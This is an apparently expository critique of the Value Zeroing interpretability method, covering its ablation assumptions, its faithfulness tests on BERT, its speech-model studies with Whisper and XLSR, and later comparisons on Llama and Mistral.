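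One sentence, which Mohebbi chose because the graph was interesting, isn't enough to show that RoBERTa lines up the two clauses and then uses *win* and *or* to choose a contrasting verb such as *lose*. The scores fit human expectations, which makes them plausible but doesn't make them faithful. By layer 9, the vector for *win* also contains context from earlier layers, so a high score there may not come from the word itself.

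The high scores in the last layer do not come from the residual connection either. Value Zeroing never removes the incoming vector, so a token's score for itself measures only what the token contributes through its own value vector.

### Is zero a neutral value?

Mohebbi says that zeroing only the value vector avoids an out-of-distribution problem, in which a model behaves unpredictably because its internal values are unlike those it normally handles. Keeping the attention weights fixed removes one cause of this problem, but a value vector of zeros may itself be unusual.

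Circuit researchers often switch off parts of a model to see which ones matter, so they have debated at length whether to use zero as the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats zero as an arbitrary choice that can push a model far from its usual values. It prefers mean ablation, which replaces a value with its average over many inputs, or resample ablation, which replaces it with the value from a different input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tests a constant chosen to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but acknowledges that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

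Mean ablation also measures a slightly different kind of influence than zeroing, because it removes only what distinguishes a token's value vector from the average. In the two-token example, the average of the value vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 2) is (0.05, 1). Replacing each vector with this average changes the output by 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, which reverses the order that zeroing gave. These changes match the attention weights only because two vectors are always equally far from their average. In practice, the average would come from a large sample of text.

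The difference can be much smaller in real models. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, examined the individual numbers in the weighted sums of value vectors, before the output projection. Most of them centred on zero, though a minority did not. In RoBERTa-large, they replaced a random half of these numbers and measured how often the model still predicted the right word:

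| Replacement value | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 52.6% |
| Mean | 51.1% |
| Zero | 48.7% |
| Values from random inputs | 16.1% to 24.8% |

Zeroing did slightly worse than substituting the mean, but the gap was smaller than the variation between zeroing runs. This is reassuring about zeroing in the kind of encoder Mohebbi studies, but it doesn't directly test Value Zeroing, because Pochinkov and colleagues altered the sum over all tokens and measured general damage to the model, not the ranking of tokens.

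How much the choice of replacement value matters also depends on how much of the model is replaced. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), replacing everything outside a chosen set of components with zeros preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases, while using resampled values preserved it in only 3%. When the researchers replaced just the chosen components, zeros and resampled values gave results only seven points apart. Value Zeroing is closer to the second case because it zeroes one token's value vector in one layer.

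Small interventions can still give conflicting results. A hobbyist's post on the forum LessWrong, *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1*, describes an experiment on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing one attention head's output reduced a pattern of activity associated with repeated text by 57%, while replacing that output with its mean increased the pattern by 7%.

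BERT's value vectors for separators are short, which suggests that a vector of zeros may not be so unusual for the model. Mohebbi's statement that there is no out-of-distribution problem is too confident, but the problem is probably modest for encoders. Recomputing Value Zeroing with average value vectors in place of zeros would show whether the ranking of tokens changes.

### From a layer score to a prediction

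Value Zeroing removes one token at a time, which can understate the influence of tokens that contribute the same information. Suppose a third token, C, also contributes (0, 0.4) to A, and A's own contribution stays the same. The output is now (1.08, 0.8). Zeroing either B or C alone gives a cosine distance of 0.040, compared with 0.062 for B when C was absent. Zeroing both gives 0.196, more than twice the sum of their separate scores. The method can therefore understate the influence of two cues in a sentence, such as *great* and *liked*, even when the attention weights stay fixed. Researchers can zero several tokens together, as Mohebbi does for the short audio frames that make up a spoken word, but they have to decide in advance which tokens to group.

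A high score also doesn't show that the model used the information in its answer. Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024), in *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, acknowledge this and add a second method, value patching. They used Wikipedia biographies with two to six words that reveal the subject's gender, and asked BERT and GPT-2 to predict the last pronoun. One text begins "Ron Masak is an American actor". They made a second version with every cue reversed, starting with "Amy Willinsky" and "actress". They then ran the original text again with one token's value vector taken from the reversed version, at one layer, and measured

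$$p_t - p_t^{\neg j}$$

where $p_t$ is the original probability of the correct pronoun and $p_t^{\neg j}$ is its probability after the replacement. The attention weights at that layer stay the same, as in Value Zeroing, but the new value vector comes from a real text, so it avoids the objection to zeros. It also changes mainly the information about gender, while zeroing removes everything the token contributes.

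The two methods largely agreed. BERT relied mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the later ones, both to form the vector for the missing pronoun and to predict the pronoun. The exception was GPT-2 on texts with only two cues, a first name and a last name, where replacing the first name had the larger effect on the prediction. Amirzadeh and colleagues suggest this is because a last name gives little information about gender unless the model has memorized the person. For BERT, a norm-based measure also gave results consistent with Value Zeroing, as expected from their similar calculations. The agreement is encouraging, but it covers one grammatical task, two small models and only texts where they predicted the pronoun correctly.

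## How Mohebbi tests whether a measure is faithful

Nobody can check a context-mixing score against the right answer, because there is no independent record of how a model combined its input. Researchers have often compared scores with gradients instead. Jain and Wallace did this for attention weights in 2019, and the *GlobEnc* group did it for its own measure in 2022. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and co-authors object that gradient methods disagree considerably with one another. If two of them rank the words of a sentence differently, a measure can't match both, so agreement with gradients can't establish that the measure is faithful.

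Mohebbi and his coauthors propose using tasks in which researchers already know which word matters. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the choice between *do* and *does* depends only on the plural noun *pictures*, which is called the cue word. If a model reliably chooses *do*, it must be using the cue, and a faithful measure should show this. This expectation is strong for the model as a whole but weaker for any single layer, because the sentence's grammar doesn't determine where in the network the information reaches the gap.

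### The BLiMP experiments

The sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Mohebbi and co-authors chose five sets, 4,276 sentences in all, covering agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun (*these museums*), and between a reflexive pronoun and the noun it refers to. They used half the sentences to fine-tune BERT to choose between the right word and the wrong one, and kept the other half for testing. They tested both the original BERT, which chose correctly 96% of the time, and the fine-tuned version, which did so 99% of the time.

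Some of the sentences, unlike the example about Martha, contain more than one cue to the answer. In "Many teenagers were helping ___", where the choice is between *themselves* and *herself*, *many*, *teenagers* and *were* all mark the plural.

In the first test, cue alignment, Mohebbi and co-authors scaled each layer's scores for the masked word to add up to one and recorded the cue's share. They also computed average precision, which depends only on how the tokens rank. For a cue of one token, it is 1 if the cue ranks first, 1/2 if second, and so on.

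Across all layers, Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing measures did. Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. The norm-based measure that covers attention alone did much better than raw attention, but the version that adds the residual connection and layer normalization made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue. Value Zeroing had the same advantage on RoBERTa and ELECTRA, though Mohebbi and co-authors repeated only the cue alignment test on those models.

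This is a test of plausibility, although the human expectation behind it is better founded than usual, since BERT could hardly reach 96% without the cues. But a measure also scores higher if it favours the cue in every layer, including layers where BERT may not be using it.

The cue's share also depends on how a measure scales its scores. Cosine distance roughly squares small contributions, so if the cue contributes 0.6 and two other words contribute 0.2 each, it would raise the cue's share from 60% to 82% without any change in what the model did. Scaling probably isn't the main reason for Value Zeroing's lead, because Mohebbi and co-authors saw the same pattern with Euclidean distance, and average precision depends only on the ranking of the scores.

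The treatment of the residual connection may matter more. The extended norm-based measure credits the large residual vector to the masked word itself, which leaves little for the cue, while Value Zeroing gives the masked word no credit for it. If the masked word's own score stays in the comparison, as it apparently did, the extended measure will do badly even if it ranks the context words perfectly. It could not get an average precision above 1/2 whenever the masked word ranked first. Leaving out the masked word's own score would make the comparison fairer. (This objection is not in the paper.)

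### Comparing the scores with a probe

For the second test, Mohebbi and co-authors trained a small classifier, or probe, to tell from the masked word's vector whether the missing word should be singular or plural. They did this separately for each layer and measured the result as compression, which is 1 when the probe can only guess and rises as the vector makes the answer easier to read. They reasoned that the probe should do better in layers where the masked word draws more on the cue. These are the rank correlations between compression and cue alignment across BERT's layers:

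| Measure | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Norm-based, attention only | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection and normalization | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.86 | −0.77 |
| Gradient×Input | −0.96 | −0.99 |

BERT has only 12 layers, so each correlation is calculated from 12 points. A rank correlation on 12 independent points must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and neighbouring layers are not independent. The gap between Value Zeroing and the simpler norm-based measure is therefore too small to mean much.

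It isn't clear that a faithful measure should correlate with compression. A probe detects all the information that has accumulated in a vector, while a context-mixing score measures what a single layer adds. If the masked word's vector gained the information that the word is plural in layer 4 and kept it, compression would stay high from then on, but an accurate mixing score would fall after layer 4. Compression rises with depth in this task, so any score that also tends to rise with depth will correlate with it.

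The sudden increases in compression are better evidence. In the fine-tuned model, compression rose from 1.52 to 1.72 at layer 4 and from 2.03 to 2.45 at layer 9, and Value Zeroing also showed more use of the cue in those two layers. A correlation with the increase in compression at each layer would have tested the idea more directly.

Mohebbi and co-authors conclude from the large negative correlations that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing single layers. They calculated how strongly the correct answer responded to the token vectors at each layer. In the early layers, the information about number is still in the cue's vector, so the answer depends on that vector. Once the masked word's vector contains the information, changing the cue's vector has less effect. Gradient scores for the cue should therefore fall with depth, even if they describe the prediction accurately. The result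 is a good reason not to use gradients to measure mixing in a layer, but it isn't evidence that they explain predictions badly.

### Blanking out words

Only the third test is aimed at faithfulness. Mohebbi and co-authors replaced one token of the input at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the fall in the probability of the correct answer:

$$p(y_t \mid e) - p(y_t \mid e \setminus e_i)$$

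Here $y_t$ is the correct word, $e$ is the full input, and $e \setminus e_i$ is the input without token $i$. The probability covers only the two candidate words, so it would be 0.5 if BERT had no preference. They then correlated these blank-out scores with each measure's scores for the whole model, using rollout to combine the layers:

| Measure | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | −0.01 | 0.00 |
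| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norm-based, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norm-based, with residual connection and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing came first in both versions of BERT, but 0.31 is a modest correlation for a measure presented as faithful. Part of the reason may be the test itself. In a sentence with one cue, blanking any other token should change very little, so the order of the other tokens is mostly noise. If a measure always ranks the cue first, as the blank-out scores should, and orders the rest at random, its expected rank correlation over $n$ tokens is

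$$\frac{3}{n+1}$$

For a sentence of ten tokens this is 0.27, almost exactly what Value Zeroing achieved. (The calculation is not in the paper, and assumes that the correlations are averages over sentences.) Value Zeroing therefore scores about as well as one would expect of a measure that finds the cue but gives no reliable information about the other words. Such a measure would still be much better than raw attention, but this result wouldn't validate the full table of token pairs that Mohebbi wants to recover.

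The table also shows that a measure does not always improve when it covers more of the layer. Adding the residual connection and normalization to the norm-based measure lowered its correlation from 0.19 to −0.08 before fine-tuning and from 0.14 to −0.17 afterwards. Mohebbi and co-authors attribute the failures of the earlier measures to the parts of the layer those measures omit, especially the feed-forward network. That could be right, but Value Zeroing also differs from them in other ways, including how it treats the residual connection. A version of Value Zeroing that measured the change before the feed-forward network would isolate that network's effect.

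Mohebbi distrusts blanking out a token as a way to measure mixing because it changes the model's attention weights. Blanking is easier to defend in this test, where the aim is to find what affects the final answer. Using sentences with a single cue also helps, because no other cue can support the same answer once that one is gone.

But the model can still rely on other words instead. In one example, BERT had to complete "The pictures of some hat ___ scaring Marcus", and blanking *pictures* lowered the probability of the plural verb by 0.99. If BERT had only lost its evidence, the probability should have fallen to around 0.5. BERT must instead have become almost certain of the singular, most likely because it now treated *hat* as the subject. The blank-out score correctly identifies *pictures* as important, but its size partly reflects how BERT processed the altered sentence.

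The whole-model scores also depend on rollout, which *DecompX* criticized for reducing each contribution to a single number between layers. In *ReAGent* (2024), a paper on attribution for text-generating models, attention rollout on a mid-sized GPT-2 did not differ significantly from random in any of six comparisons. This result can't show whether the problem was rollout's multiplication across layers or the attention weights it multiplied. Value Zeroing's result on BERT suggests that rollout can work reasonably well with better scores for each layer.

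### French homophones

The French study is a more convincing test because it compares models that could get the same information from different places. Mohebbi and colleagues selected 1,000 recordings containing homophones such as *livre* and *livres*. They kept only recordings in which every model transcribed both the cue and the ambiguous word correctly.

Three of the models were different sizes of Whisper, which has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that writes the transcript one token at a time. The other two, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, have only an encoder and produce the transcript directly from its output. When Whisper reaches *livres*, it can determine that the noun is plural from the sound of *les* or from the written *les* it has just produced, whereas the XLSR models can use only the sound.

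Mohebbi and colleagues used automatic alignment to find the audio frames for each spoken word, about 19 on average, and scored those frames as a group. They compared the Value Zeroing results with those from attention weights and the 2020 norm-based measure, and with results from the same models before training.

In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, notably layers 10, 12 and 15. In the medium-sized Whisper, it contributed a great deal in the decoder but little in the encoder, apart from a slight rise in a few late layers. Value Zeroing and the norm-based measure gave largely similar results, though the cue's contribution in the decoder was higher under Value Zeroing. Raw attention weights were nearly uniform and showed no clear pattern.

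A probe for singular and plural supported the findings for the encoders. Its accuracy rose sharply around layer 10 in the XLSR models and at layer 20 in the medium-sized Whisper, where Value Zeroing had also shown more use of the cue. The probe was uninformative for Whisper's decoder, where it was almost perfect even on an untrained model, presumably because the written word *livres* was enough to identify the plural without context.

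Mohebbi and colleagues then removed the cue and measured how much less confident the models became in the correct spelling. Silencing the cue in the audio greatly reduced the XLSR models' confidence but hardly affected Whisper's. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they blanked the written cue in its decoder, even with the audio intact. As a check, they silenced the ambiguous word itself, which should reduce confidence in any model.

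This is good evidence that the context-mixing scores reflect something real. They located the cue's influence in the encoder for one family of models and in the decoder for the other, and changing the input confirmed both results. The confirmation is coarse, because the removal test shows which source of information a model needs but doesn't test the scores for individual layers. It also gives no reason to prefer Value Zeroing to the norm-based measure, since both produced essentially the same results.

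### Several cues and repeated training

When a text has several cues, there is no single right answer to check a measure against, so Amirzadeh and colleagues, in their study of gendered biographies, compared Value Zeroing with value patching, which measures the effect on the model's prediction. BERT still relied more on the first cue and GPT-2 on later ones when the researchers replaced the names with *he* or *she*, so these patterns don't seem to depend on the names.

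Raw attention and attention rollout showed a seemingly random pattern, which Amirzadeh and colleagues took as confirmation that raw weights are ineffective. The agreement between Value Zeroing and value patching is stronger evidence for this than the seemingly random pattern, because nobody knew in advance which cue a model should prefer. Amirzadeh and colleagues could not include the norm-based measure for GPT-2 because no implementation was available.

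Like the French study, this one left out the models' errors, which for GPT-2 made up 33% of cases before fine-tuning and 22% afterwards. Value Zeroing therefore remains largely untested against Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that a faithful method also account for a model's errors.

In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) examined a more basic requirement, reliability. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. They trained the same speech model nine times from different random starting points on each of three tasks: identifying the speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and recognizing a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task. They then applied four standard attribution methods, two based on gradients and two on altering the input, and checked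 how closely the results for each pair of models matched on the most important 20% of the input.

Agreement was mostly below 60%. Averaging the scores over whole words did not help. Altering whole words from the start helped, but only for commands, where the answer depends on particular words. Shen and colleagues conclude that standard attribution methods are generally unreliable for speech.

That conclusion follows only if models with near-identical behaviour use the same parts of the recording. A speaker's voice is present throughout a recording, so nine models could identify it from nine different passages, and a faithful method would then give nine different results. Shen and colleagues suggest that redundant information explains the low agreement on gender and speaker identity. They did not test Value Zeroing, which the French study applied to whole words in a task that depends on particular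 words. The other methods were most reliable in that setting, but nobody appears to have repeated the French study across training runs.

### Independent tests on larger models

Researchers outside Mohebbi's group have since used Value Zeroing on models with billions of parameters. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) studied a 7-billion-parameter model that transcribes English speech and then translates the transcript, with the audio still available. They tested whether the model uses the audio at all during translation. Value Zeroing attributed only 2.3% of the contributions to the audio. The figure rose to 3.5% when they added training examples that went straight from speech to translation, and to 5.1% when they instead trained the model with some corrupted transcripts.

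In a separate test, Romero-Díaz and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the words in the transcripts with fluent but unrelated text. The original model's translations got worse almost as fast as they did without the audio. The second model was slightly more robust and the third much more so, which is the same order that Value Zeroing gave. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the researchers made no comparison with attention weights, but the result resembles the French one in that a model with both speech and text relied mainly on the text.

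The least favourable evidence comes from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, which compared Value Zeroing with last-layer raw attention and several other methods on Llama and Mistral models. One of its tests removes the highest-ranked words from a text, and another adds them back to an empty one. Both record how often the model's classification differs from the original. Two other tests blank words at random, with probabilities based on their scores, and adjust the scores so that every method keeps the same number of words on average. One of these keeps the important words and measures how well the output is preserved, while the other removes them and measures how much the output changes.

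| Test | Model | Value Zeroing | Raw attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing top words (higher is better) | Llama 8B | 0.286 | 0.276 | 0.231 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.283 | 0.302 | 0.238 |
| Adding top words (lower is better) | Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.213 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.162 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| Randomly keeping important words (higher is better) | Llama 70B | 0.593 | 0.619 | 0.510 |
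| Randomly removing important words (higher is better) | Llama 70B | 0.378 | 0.416 | 0.377 |

Value Zeroing did slightly better than raw attention on the smaller Llama and worse on Mistral and the larger Llama. In the last row it did no better than random. It also took about 45 seconds per film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.3 seconds for attention weights.

Another version of the random tests held the attention weights at their original values while blanking words. This is close to the reasoning behind Value Zeroing, so the test ought to suit it. On one of the two smaller models, Value Zeroing came first of nine methods when the test removed important words, with 0.532 against 0.516 for attention. On the other, it tied with attention at 0.609, barely above random at 0.602.

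All these tests concern the model's final output, so they don't show whether attention weights describe mixing within a layer. The results do weaken the broader claim in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* that Value Zeroing explains a model's decisions more faithfully than the alternatives. The difference from BLiMP, where raw attention did worse than random, may come from the models or the task. A film review usually contains many words that reveal the writer's opinion, so a method can do well without finding any particular one. Value Zeroing also tends to understate the importance of words that carry the same information as each other.
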